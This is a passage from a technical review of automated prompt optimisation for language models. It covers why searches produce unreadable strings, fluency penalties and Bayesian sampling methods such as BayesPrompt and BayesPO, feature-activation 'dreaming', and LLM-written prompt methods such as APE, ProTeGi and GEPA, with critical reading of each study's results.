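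Deleting a single token from the AutoPrompt prompts reduced accuracy on CommitmentBank by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the token's position. The paper's abstract describes the prompts as highly sensitive to deletion, while its conclusion describes them as relatively robust. Losses of this size could support either description.

### What happens inside the model

Two prompts can produce the same output through different internal calculations. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, studied this with factual questions and two small OPT models. To ask which continent a place is in, a person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the answer. AutoPrompt produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which worked better.

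The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, answered correctly 46.1% of the time with AutoPrompt's prompts and 28.8% of the time with handwritten ones. AutoPrompt's prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the handwritten ones. Kervadec and colleagues then looked at which internal units became active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between different kinds, including soft prompts. The overlap between kinds tended to be higher in the larger model.

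Kervadec and colleagues also identified the units typical of each kind of prompt and the tokens that activated them most strongly. Units typical of handwritten prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, including verbs and grammatical function words. In the smaller model, units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to many terms from computer code. In the larger one, they responded to more ordinary words, but still to few grammatical ones. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that only natural language uses the parts of the model specialised for language. The evidence is limited, though, because only four units in each model were typical of AutoPrompt's prompts.

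*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* also finds internal differences. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell evil twins from original prompts using the internal vector for the last token. The probes were highly accurate, even when they could use only a few of the numbers in the vector. They performed near chance at separating two sets of natural prompts, as expected, but also at separating natural prompts from random ones. The second result is surprising because random prompts should be at least as unusual for the model as evil twins. The vector for the last token depends heavily on which token that is, so the probes may partly have learned that evil twins tend to end with different tokens.

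The researchers then tested whether the evil twins depended more on these distinctive numbers than the original prompts did. They expected this because evil twins are often more sensitive to changes in their tokens. They set the most distinctive numbers to zero and measured how the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. This had a larger effect than setting random numbers to zero, but contrary to their hypothesis, the effect was about the same for evil twins as for original prompts in most layers. Some models did show larger changes in the first and last layers.

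Finally, the researchers compared how the models processed the two kinds of prompt. At each layer, they converted the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last, and calculated the KL divergence between each twin and its original. In instruction-tuned models, the two started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, the prompts differed more in the early layers but also converged near the end. Convergence was expected because the search selected twins with similar outputs, but the earlier differences show that a model can reach those outputs through quite different intermediate states.

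Different internal activity doesn't necessarily mean a different kind of processing. A string with two useful words and eight odd ones will activate units in the model that respond to the odd words, even if those words don't affect its answer. Kervadec and colleagues say they don't know how the units they found contribute to the right answer.

### Quirks of one model or shared meaning

Some researchers regard unreadable strings as bugs in a particular model. If that is right, the strings have no meaning, and researchers can learn little from them except how to fix the model. The strings' heavy use of rare tokens and their low internal overlap with natural prompts both fit this view.

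In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that the strings contain information that many models can use. They start from a readable text, shuffle its words and insert exclamation marks. They then use a GCG-based search to find the string from which Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B can best reconstruct the original.

They tested the strings on questions that the models could answer only by using the text. One set had 100 invented facts, such as a new packaging initiative by a company that doesn't exist. The other had 100 fairly easy arithmetic word problems. The questions themselves stayed in plain English. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B:

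| Text | Facts, search models | Facts, other models | Arithmetic, search models | Arithmetic, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 98 | 74 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 48 | 54 | 16 | 27 |
| After the search | 90 | 80 | 31 | 54 |

The middle row shows what models can do with the original words in the wrong order. On arithmetic, the search doubled the accuracy of models that weren't used in it, from 27% to 54%, so it must have added something those models could use. It may have partly undone the shuffling by bringing related words back together, or it may have added cues that people don't recognise, but these averages don't show which.

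Duan and colleagues also tried to measure how much the original words contribute. They shortened the arithmetic problems to the 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, and Llama-3-70B solved only 24% of them, compared with 75% for the optimised strings. The difference could mean that the optimised strings contain much more than keywords, or that the shortened problems lost necessary information. In their example, a girl collects seven starfish with five arms each and one with 14 arms. The shortened version leaves out the number 14, which makes the problem impossible to solve, while the optimised string keeps all the numbers. If the other shortened problems have similar gaps, the comparison is weak evidence that the optimised strings carry hidden meaning.

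In another experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 1,000 good, readable answers, each paired with an optimised string in place of its original instruction. GPT-4o then compared these models' responses with those of models trained on readable instructions. The models trained on strings scored 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2%, where 50% means that the two did equally well.

On a separate set of standard tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either readable instructions or optimised strings, and 58.2% in a control trained on answers alone, so most of what it learned could have come from the answers. The instructions mattered more for Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0% with readable instructions, 74.8% with strings and 63.1% with answers alone. This is better evidence that the strings give a model information about the task.

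Duan and colleagues studied how a model extracts this information, and their account is similar to that of Rakotonirina and colleagues. Deleting a token that also occurs in the original text usually changes the model's internal state more than deleting one that doesn't. The internal state for the string also becomes more like the state for the original text as the model processes the question. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and use the context to infer how the remaining words fit together.

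Models can do something similar with text that no search has optimised. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) reports that models often translated text correctly even when random typing errors had made the instructions hardly readable to people. Sometimes the models first tried to repair the instruction or decode it as a cipher. The names of the two languages and the sentence to translate were still legible, which was probably enough for the models to guess the task.

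### What transfer between models can show

Melamed and colleagues gave 100 evil twins found on Vicuna-7B to a range of other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt, on a scale from 1 to 3. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71 strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Sonnet for 54. Claude 3 Haiku did worst, with 36 top ratings and 59 of the lowest. These models are from 2024 or earlier.

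Most of the strings therefore don't depend on one model's weights alone. But the search for these twins started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and any model that recognises "aerate soil" can write an answer about aerating soil. Giving the models only the recognisable words from each string would have shown how much the rest of the string contributed.

For the invented facts in the experiment by Duan and colleagues, the five models that took no part in the search rank in the same order on the shuffled text as on the optimised strings. Llama-3-8B comes last (29% on shuffled text and 63% on optimised strings), and Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5 tie for first place (73% and 93%). This suggests that success with the strings depends largely on a general ability to make sense of jumbled words, though with only five models, the match could partly be luck.

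Searches that start from arbitrary tokens avoid the problem of leftover words. Melamed and colleagues ran such searches on Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Strings from larger models transferred very well to smaller ones, but strings from smaller models did worse on larger ones. Deng and colleagues found the opposite with RLPrompt. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Melamed and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the divergence on the new model by the divergence on the original one. A string that was already a poor match on the original model can therefore appear to transfer well.

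Even good transfer between models with similar training doesn't establish that a string has meaning, because the models may share quirks. Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on three copies of OPT-1.3B with random, untrained weights, and the prompts it produced had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. The strings' effects must therefore depend on something that models learn. The researchers suggest that transfer arises from the transformer design combined with web training data, much of which different models share. A strange association in that data could affect many models without corresponding to anything a person would call meaning.

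Poor transfer is also hard to interpret. Another model's tokeniser may split the same string differently, and a weaker model may fail on any noisy text. Transfer also depends on the search method, since a string that has to work on two models from the start is more likely to work on a third. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) used pairs of models in this way to find more transferable prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, report that the prompts that transferred best contained more English words and were less sensitive to order.

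The clearest test of hidden meaning would be whether strings still transfer without any of the original words. Duan and colleagues tried a search that started without those words and could not add them. They report, without giving figures, that the resulting strings performed much worse, and they accept that their usual strings are not completely unnatural. They blame the poor performance on the weakness of current search methods, and a better search might find cues that only models recognise. For now, much of what these strings convey to other models seems to come from words that a person could also recognise.

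## Adding a readability term to the search

If much of an optimised string's effect comes from recognisable words, a search might be able to keep the effect without the gibberish. The obvious approach is to penalise improbable text during the search. This usually makes strings more fluent, but many searches still fail to find fluent text, and reading a fluent string can still reveal little about what it does to the model.

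### The penalised objective

Suppose we have several examples, each with an input x and a wanted output y, and we want one prompt s that works for all of them. The penalised objective is

Σ [−log P(y | s, x)] + λ × [−log P(s)],

where the sum runs over the examples. The first part is the task loss. In the second part, P(s) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt itself, and we can call −log P(s) the prior cost. It equals the number of tokens in the prompt times the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity. The constant λ determines how much extra task loss the search will accept in return for a more probable prompt.

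Setting λ to 1 gives the objective a precise meaning. According to Bayes' rule, the probability that s is the prompt behind the data is

P(s | data) ∝ P(s) × Π P(y | s, x),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the product runs over the examples. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the penalised objective with λ = 1, plus a constant that is the same for every prompt. The prompt with the lowest total is therefore the most probable one given the data. Statisticians call this probability the posterior, because it comes after seeing the data. Any other value of λ amounts to raising P(s) to the power λ before applying the rule.

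Three invented strings show how sensitive the result is to λ. The losses are in nats (natural-log units), so each extra nat means a probability about 2.7 times lower.

| String | Task loss per example | Prior cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 2 | 90 |
| Clear instruction | 5 | 35 |
| Bland sentence | 12 | 20 |

With a single example, the totals are 2 + 90λ for the gibberish, 5 + 35λ for the clear instruction and 12 + 20λ for the bland sentence. The gibberish has the lowest total if λ is below about 0.055, the bland sentence if λ is above about 0.47, and the clear instruction only between those values. The range depends on the numbers in these totals, which nobody knows before running the search.

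The number of examples matters just as much. These are the totals with λ = 1:

| String | 1 example | 3 examples | 18 examples | 19 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 92 | 96 | 126 | 128 |
| Clear instruction | 40 | 50 | 125 | 130 |
| Bland sentence | 32 | 56 | 236 | 248 |

With one or two examples, the bland sentence wins because its poor performance on so few examples doesn't outweigh its advantage under the prior. The clear instruction wins with 3 to 18 examples. With 19 or more, the gibberish wins again, because its advantage of 3 nats per example over the clear instruction adds up to more than its fixed 55-nat disadvantage under the prior.

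In Bayesian inference, evidence is supposed to outweigh the prior eventually, as it does here. More data would also expose a gibberish string that fitted the first few examples by luck. But if the gibberish really does predict the outputs better, it will overtake the clear instruction under any fixed prior once there are enough examples, and some users need a readable prompt however much data there is. To keep the clear instruction ahead, λ has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. With 100 examples, λ would have to be between about 5.5 and 47.

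### FluentPrompt

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, made one of the earlier attempts to build fluency into a gradient search. Their method, FluentPrompt, takes a gradient step on the prompt's vectors, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and projects each vector onto the nearest token before the next step. The noise leads different runs to different prompts. The weights on task loss and prior cost add up to 1, and of the five weights they tried for the prior cost, the smallest, 0.003, worked best. They tested ten-token prompts on GPT-2 Large:

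| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Log perplexity without penalty | Log perplexity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 87.6 | 88.9 | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 75.3 | 86.4 | 14.3 | 10.4 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 74.6 | 76.4 | 15.0 | 10.1 |

The penalty made the prompts both more accurate and more fluent, so improving one need not worsen the other. But the prompts were still far from fluent on average. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a log perplexity of 10.8, only slightly worse than the scores in the last column.

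The best individual prompts were much more fluent. One consisted of the name Kubrick and the film title "The Shining". It had a perplexity of 13.1 and sorted film reviews with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 66.5% without a prompt. A comparable gibberish prompt scored 87.6% with a perplexity of more than a million.

The Kubrick prompt is readable, but it isn't an instruction. Shi and colleagues found no prompt that described its task, and suggest this may be because GPT-2 Large was never trained to follow instructions. They did find that effective prompts tended to be about the subject of the task. When GPT-3 continued the ten best film-review prompts, the resulting texts contained an average of 23.4 words from a short list that included "movie" and "director", compared with 1.3 for texts that began with random sentences.

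Effective prompts also tended to correct the model's bias towards certain answers. After the neutral sentence "This is a movie review", a model should give "positive" and "negative" equal probability, but it may give more to the word that was more common in its training text. Prompts that made the answers' probabilities more equal after such a sentence were generally more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for product reviews and 0.43 for news. This could explain why some of the best prompts for film reviews contained words like "disappointing". Such a word makes "negative" more likely, offsetting a bias towards "positive", whereas a reader would probably take it as a verdict on the film.

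### Why the search can miss fluent text

A search can fail to find readable text even when such text scores better on its objective. Nando Tezoh and colleagues provide good evidence of this in their BayesPrompt experiments, which search for questions that lead a small Llama model to known answers. They argue that this task is ill-posed, meaning that it lacks a unique and stable solution, if the only aim is to make the answer probable. Very different strings can make the same answer probable. To address this, they add the prior term with λ = 1.

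They tried this objective with GCG, which they then call regularised GCG, and with a sampling method. Instead of looking for the single best question, the sampler draws questions at random in proportion to their posterior probability. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from long before language models:

1. Start with a fluent question written by the reverse model, the one trained to work backwards from answers.
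2. Choose an edit at random. The sampler replaces one or two tokens 60% of the time, inserts one 20% of the time and deletes one 20% of the time.
3. If the edit needs a new token, draw it from the ordinary model's predictions given the text to the left. (A variant uses the reverse model, the text to the right and the answer.)
4. Accept or reject the edited question according to the rule below, then return to step 2. At the end of the run, output the current question.

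Let q be the current question, q′ the edited one and a the answer. The sampler accepts the edit with probability

min(1, [π(q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [π(q) × Q(q′ | q)]),

where π(q) = P(q) × P(a | q), and Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q. Suppose the edit increases the total cost by 2 nats, and that the sampler is as likely to propose the edit as to propose undoing it. It then accepts the edit with probability e⁻², or about 14%. These occasional steps to worse questions help it to leave a local minimum. The Q terms are necessary because step 3 already favours likely tokens, and without a correction the sampler would count fluency twice.

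For the 371 trivia answers, the researchers compared the resulting questions with the real ones on two measures, how probable they made the answer and how fluent they were:

| Method | Start | Probability of the answer | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random tokens | Much higher than for real questions | Far below real questions |
| GCG | Reverse model | Much higher | Better, but still far below |
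| PEZ | Random tokens | Similar | Far below |
| PEZ | Reverse model | Similar | Better, but still far below |
| Regularised GCG | Random tokens | Similar | Far below |
| Regularised GCG | Reverse model | Lower | Fairly close |
| Sampling | Reverse model | Slightly lower | Closest |

The two rows for regularised GCG use the same objective, so both have the same best string, but their searches started from different text. The search that started from random tokens ended in gibberish, while the one that started from a fluent question stayed fairly fluent. The lack of a readability prior is therefore only part of the reason for unreadable strings, since adding one did little to help when the search started from random tokens.

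GCG likely struggles because a token's readability penalty depends on the tokens before it, and after a run of gibberish the model may not consider any token likely. Replacing one token with a sensible word therefore does little for fluency until the words around it make sense too. Thompson and colleagues describe a similar problem with two-token words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "passport" into "pass" and "port", and "luggage" into "lug" and "gage". A search that changes one token at a time can get from "passport" to "luggage" only through "lugport" or "passgage", and either one would sharply increase the penalty.

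Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, report a failure where a better, readable answer is known to exist. They gave the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a standing instruction to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then searched for the instruction that would make those numbers most probable. On average over enough data, no instruction can do better than the original, for the same reason that a KL divergence can't be negative. These are the results for four animals:

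| Instruction | Loss on the numbers | Negative log-probability of the instruction (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.410 | 2.80 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 0.517 | 4.38 |
| None | 0.523 | – |

The original instruction did better on both measures than either result from GCG, so a perfect search would have returned it with or without the penalty. With the penalty, GCG found text that was more fluent but barely more useful than no instruction. This shows that gibberish from GCG can be far from the best string. It doesn't show that readable text is always best, because the data here came from a readable instruction.

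### Do the sampled questions make sense?

Nando Tezoh and colleagues used a language model to judge which of four methods had produced the most plausible question for each answer. Sampling won 329 times, PEZ 23, GCG 13 and regularised GCG 6. Most of the sampled questions scored between 0.9 and 1 out of 1 for grammar, while the other methods' questions mostly scored around 0.4 or 0.5.

The comparison was uneven, however, because the sampler started from a fluent question while the other three methods started from random tokens. Once it had settled, the sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits, which the researchers take as a sign that it started in a good region and needed only small adjustments. If so, much of the fluency may have come from the reverse model. Including that model's unedited questions in the comparison would have shown how much the sampling added.

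The judge's instructions gave the most weight to whether a question pointed to the answer, but they also mentioned naturalness and non-English characters. A fluent question could therefore beat three strings of gibberish fairly easily, even if it matched the answer poorly. Many of the printed examples do match poorly. For a question about when Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, the sampler produced "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?" For one about where the video game *Metal Gear Solid 3* takes place, it produced the ungrammatical "what of what world was set in what show?"

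The paper prints 13 examples of this kind, with what appears to be the model's answer beside each question. Only two of the sampled questions led to the intended answer, although GCG did no better. The model has only a billion parameters and presumably didn't know many of the answers, which limits how often any question could elicit them.

The three invented strings suggest another reason. Each search used only one answer and λ = 1, and under those conditions the bland sentence scores better than the clear instruction. A question about the Michigan game has to mention Michigan and Ohio State, and those names lower its prior probability. A vaguer question can score better if the names would have raised the probability of the answer only a little.

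### BayesPO and parallel tempering

The sampler in BayesPrompt chooses its edits without the gradient. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses the gradient to propose replacement tokens and Metropolis-Hastings to decide whether to accept them. Its objective, called the energy, is again the task loss plus the prior cost, with λ = 1.

At each position, the sampler proposes a token with embedding e′ in place of the current one with probability proportional to

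exp(−½ g · (e′ − e) − d / (2α)),

where g is the gradient at the current embedding e, d measures how far apart the embeddings are, and α sets the typical size of a step. The first term is half the first-order estimate with its sign reversed, so tokens that should lower the energy come up more often. The second discourages long jumps, for which the estimate is less reliable.

In the earlier example with "film", the estimated changes were −2.1 for "good", −1.6 for "very" and +1.2 for "dull". If we ignore distance, the sampler would propose "good" about half the time, "very" about 40% of the time and "dull" about 10% of the time. An unfavourable estimate therefore makes the sampler less likely to propose a token but never rules it out, whereas GCG never proposes a token outside its shortlists.

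Even so, changing one token at a time can leave the sampler stuck, so Zhou and Ou add parallel tempering, a technique from physics. They run several copies of the search at different temperatures. A copy at temperature T divides all energies by T before accepting or rejecting a change. If the proposal terms cancel out, a change that raises the energy by 4 nats is accepted 1.8% of the time at T = 1 and 13.5% of the time at T = 2. The hotter copies therefore explore more widely. Copies at neighbouring temperatures sometimes exchange prompts, and a proposed exchange always goes ahead if it would give the cooler copy a prompt with lower energy.

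Zhou and Ou illustrate this with Li Bai's "Quiet Night Thought", a well-known Chinese poem. They gave the model the poem's last line and asked for the line before it, starting the search from the poem's first line. The first line follows naturally from the title, but the third line fits better before the last. The search never left the first line with a single copy, but it found the third line with nine copies at temperatures from 1 to 2.

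The main test covered 24 simple tasks, such as making nouns plural or translating words. For each task, a language model generated an instruction from a few examples, and BayesPO then revised it using six examples. Average accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy improved on 13 tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. Accuracy on one task, giving the second letter of a word, rose by 53 percentage points, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the average gain. Without that task, the average improvement is about one point, which is weak evidence that the method helps in general.

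The energy also proved to be an unreliable guide to accuracy:

| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the second letter of a word | 178 | 91 | 10 | 63 |
| Say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 236 | 129 | 8 | 34 |
| List the words that start with a given letter | 191 | 141 | 33 | 14 |
| Pick out the animals from a list | 324 | 147 | 81 | 49 |

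The search lowered the energy on all four tasks, but accuracy fell on two of them. Zhou and Ou attribute this to overfitting, which means learning patterns in the examples that don't hold in general. For the animal task, the revised prompt included the phrase "4-5 characters", which probably suited the six examples but not the test questions. The prior does little to prevent this, because a prompt that restricts word length can still be fluent.

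Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found in *GFlowPO* that the probability of the correct training outputs was only weakly related to test accuracy on most of their tasks. They replaced it with the number of correct training answers and multiplied that by P(s). This avoids that problem but changes the balance between task and prior. Going from three correct answers to six adds only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, to the log score, so a difference of even a few nats in log P(s) outweighs it. They also kept a separate list of the most accurate prompts so that the search would not lose a good prompt for being slightly less fluent.

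Because of the extra sampling, BayesPO also takes about ten times as long as the method that guesses the initial instructions. Zhou and Ou recommend it mainly for prompts that people will use many times.

### Text that activates a chosen feature

Fluency plays a different role when the aim is to learn what part of a model responds to. Gibberish explains little in that case, but a fluent string that barely activates the part may be misleading. Thompson and colleagues call this kind of search "dreaming". For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximise

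f(t) − (λ/n) × [−log P(t)],

where f(t) is the strength of the activation. They found that the best λ varies widely from one target to another, so they don't choose one. Their extension of GCG develops eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10, and the user picks from the results.

In one test, the target was the word "grand" as the next word after a 12-token prompt. The score is the gap between the model's raw score for "grand" and its highest raw score for any other word, so a positive score means that "grand" is the most likely next word:

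| Prompt | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | −2.25 | 47 |
| Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 3.48 | 115 |
| Retail Center retailer Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its | 4.23 | 211 |
| Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its | 4.87 | 1,481 |

A reader can easily guess the phrase the search was working towards, "grand opening". The second prompt, which has a perplexity of 115, already makes "grand" the most likely next word. That perplexity isn't unusual for such a short text. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile typically have a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above the average on a logarithmic scale is 121. The last prompt raises the score by another 1.39, but its perplexity is 13 times as high.

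Thompson and colleagues also compared dreaming with the usual way to study a model's internal parts, which is to search a large collection of text for the passages that activate them most. For random directions in the internal vectors of Pythia-12B, dreaming produced stronger activations than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they kept only prompts with an average cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, the Pile passages were slightly better, so much of dreaming's advantage came from unusual text.

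Such text can still be informative. One neuron responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.", and the search found that it responds even more strongly to odd combinations such as "ie example, if", as well as to the misspelling "exmaple". These strings would be hard to find by reading ordinary text, and they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several related phrases.

Later work has relied more on language models to keep the text fluent. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for this kind of search, introduces two changes to the method of Thompson and colleagues. One periodically uses a large language model to generate variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them.

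ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, begins by building several groups of prompts from tokens that the model considers likely. It then improves them with a mixture of gradient-guided swaps and swaps for likely tokens, and keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. The fluency penalty starts near zero and increases during the run, following

λₜ = λₘₐₓ / (1 + exp(−s × (t − t_mid))),

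where t is the step, t_mid is the step at which λₜ reaches half its maximum, and s controls how quickly it rises. This lets the search find a strong activation before fluency matters much.

On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a stronger activation than GCG 70.4% of the time. It beat the method of Thompson and colleagues 78.6% of the time and a gradient-free search 84.0% of the time. The comparison with Thompson and colleagues is a little unfair to their method, because part of its search goes to fluent prompts with weaker activations and the test measured only activation.

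Cardoso and colleagues then tested their suspicion that the penalty itself might smooth the search and keep it out of local minima. They ran GCG on 50 mostly difficult features with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and found that larger values led to weaker activations. A penalty can thus make the search harder, much as it made the evil twins of Melamed and colleagues less similar to the original prompts.

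The penalty could still be worthwhile if it made the strings easier to interpret. Three people, including one of the authors, rated prompts for 60 features without knowing which method had produced each prompt. The scale ran from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match to what the feature responds to). Adding a penalty with λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from both versions of GCG, but ADAPT differs from GCG in too many ways to attribute this to its penalty.

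Activation strength was the best predictor of whether a GCG prompt would be interpretable, with a correlation of 0.645. This may be because these features usually respond to something a person can name, so a prompt that activates one strongly is likely to contain it. An ADAPT prompt for two features at once reads "nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits". It isn't fluent, but a reader can tell from the recognisable words that one feature has to do with Marvel films, and might guess that the other responds to the word "bit".

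### What perplexity misses

Repetition is the simplest way for meaningless text to get a low perplexity. Suppose a string is one word repeated 20 times. The first word adds 9 nats to the loss and the second adds 4, but by then the model predicts the repetition and gives each of the remaining 18 a probability of 0.9. The total is about 15 nats, for a perplexity of 2.1, which is lower than that of almost any useful instruction.

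The most predictable prompt that Shi and colleagues list is a fragment of a web address, "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero". Its perplexity is 2.4, compared with 13.1 for the Kubrick prompt, presumably because such addresses appear often in the model's training data. With this prompt, the model classified news stories with 65.0% accuracy, compared with 49.7% without a prompt, but a reader can learn nothing about news stories from it.

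The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it uses a prompt's total surprisal (negative log-probability) or the average per token. Suppose ten tokens of gibberish have a total surprisal of 90 nats, and we add 30 tokens of a familiar legal notice at 0.1 nats each. The total rises to 93, but the average falls from 9 to about 2.3, even though the gibberish is still there. If the length can change, the search can therefore lower a penalty on the average by padding the prompt. A penalty on the total avoids this but favours short prompts, including ones too short to describe the task. The model used to measure fluency matters too, and Thompson and colleagues found that a larger one gave text that people could understand better.

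Even a perfect measure of readability would not ensure faithfulness. The prior depends only on the prompt, and the task loss depends only on how the model responds to it, so neither term compares the prompt's meaning with its effect.

In one task that Zhou and Ou tested, the model had to name the larger of two animals. With BayesPO's prompt to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant", accuracy rose from 51% to 66%. The prompt is easy to read, but someone who saw it without the task's examples would not guess that the task involved animals.

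For translation from English to French, the initial prompt mistakenly described translating from French to English. The search corrected the direction, but accuracy fell from 49% to 40%. The scores are whole numbers, so the test probably used about 100 words, and some of the drop may be chance. Still, anyone choosing between the two prompts by reading them would have picked the one that scored lower.

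## Letting a language model propose the text

A search with a fluency penalty has to find readable text among strings that are nearly all gibberish. Another approach is to have a language model write the candidates, since almost everything it writes is fluent. The search then uses task performance only to choose among them, and it can have the model rewrite the best ones. These methods differ mainly in how much information the model is given about why a candidate failed.

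### Guessing the instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced a simple version called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It works as follows:

1. Show a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs, and ask what instruction could have produced them. Sample many answers.
2. Put each proposed instruction in front of some training inputs and run the task model. Score the instruction by the share of correct outputs, or by the log-probability of the correct outputs.
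3. Keep the instructions with the best scores and test them on more examples.
4. If the candidates are still poor, ask the language model for variations on the best ones and return to step 2.
5. Output the instruction with the highest score.

The writer receives the examples in step 1, which makes it far more likely to write something relevant. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, it samples from a rough guess at the posterior rather than from the prior P(s), and the scores then correct that guess.

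However, APE gets very little information from the task model. Each instruction gets a single score, and in step 4 the writer is given an instruction that did well, but not its score on each example or the mistakes it led to. The gradient would also have provided an estimate of how every possible token swap would affect the loss, but computing it requires access to the task model's weights, which APE doesn't need.

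Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 simple language tasks with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The model writing the instructions saw five examples per task. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 tasks. The average over the middle half of the scores was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for people. APE also beat an earlier method on every task. That method asks a language model for an instruction in the same way but doesn't test several and choose among them, so this selection step improves the results.

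The rewriting in step 4 mattered much less. It improved the average candidate but mostly left the best score unchanged, and Zhou and colleagues left it out by default. BayesPO later tried to refine APE's instructions.

### Written criticism in place of a gradient

The variations in step 4 of APE have no direction, because the writer doesn't know what was wrong with the old instruction. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, tried to supply a direction in words. Their method, ProTeGi, starts from a prompt that a person has written quickly:

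1. Run the prompt on 64 labelled examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the mistakes, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Repeat this for other groups of mistakes.
3. For each reason, show the language model the prompt, the mistakes and the reason, and ask for an improved prompt.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each new prompt.
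5. Draw eight of the resulting prompts at random, test them on labelled examples, and give the more promising ones more tests.
6. Keep the best four prompts and repeat the process with each of them, for six rounds in all.

Pryzant and colleagues call the reasons in step 2 "gradients" because each describes what makes the prompt worse, and step 3 changes the prompt in the opposite direction.

One task was to decide whether a politician's statement was a lie. The first prompt told the model to use "the Context and other information", and the model wrongly accepted a senator's claim about small businesses. The written criticism was that the prompt did not mention the speaker's possible biases. The new prompt told the model to consider the context, the sources and the speaker's potential biases, so here the edit followed the criticism closely.

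Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's revisions sometimes didn't follow the criticism and redefined a concept using what the model had learned in training. In one example, a prompt for detecting hate speech was criticised for assuming that such speech was explicit and direct. The task in the new prompt was to decide whether the text targeted a group "based on their religion, gender, or other personal characteristics", with no mention of indirect language.

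A loss gradient is computed from the task model itself, whereas the language model in ProTeGi is given only the task model's mistakes, and its explanation of them can be plausible but wrong. But a language model can use a written explanation to produce a new sentence in one step. It can change "very good" directly to "not bad", a change on which GCG may get stuck.

On four classification tasks, ProTeGi raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 15.3% over the original prompts. It beat an APE-style search that only paraphrased prompts by 3.9%. In a second comparison, with 12 runs per method and fewer tests per candidate, ProTeGi's accuracy was 1 to 5 percentage points higher than the paraphrasing search's. So the criticism seems to have helped, but paraphrasing alone gave most of the improvement over the original prompts. Performance on test data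 peaked after about three rounds.

Pryzant and colleagues also ran a search that used reinforcement learning to cut, swap and paraphrase phrases. Its prompts included "Hate speech following text?" and "Sarcastic this tweet?", which are readable but scrambled. Rearranging the pieces of a fluent text evidently soon makes it less fluent.

### GEPA

ProTeGi's writer sees the wrong answers but not how the model arrived at them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the writer nearly everything that happened. GEPA is for systems that may call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call, and may use tools such as a search engine. One round looks like this:

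1. Choose a set of prompts from the pool found so far.
2. Run the system on a small batch of training tasks, and record the inputs, outputs and reasoning at the call whose prompt is due for revision.
3. Collect each task's score, together with any text that the scoring program produces, such as an error message from a compiler or a list of requirements that the answer failed to meet.
4. Show all of this to a language model, along with the current prompt. Ask it to work out what went right or wrong, and to write a new prompt.
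5. Run the system again on the same batch. If the score improves, test the new prompts on a separate set of tasks and add them to the pool.

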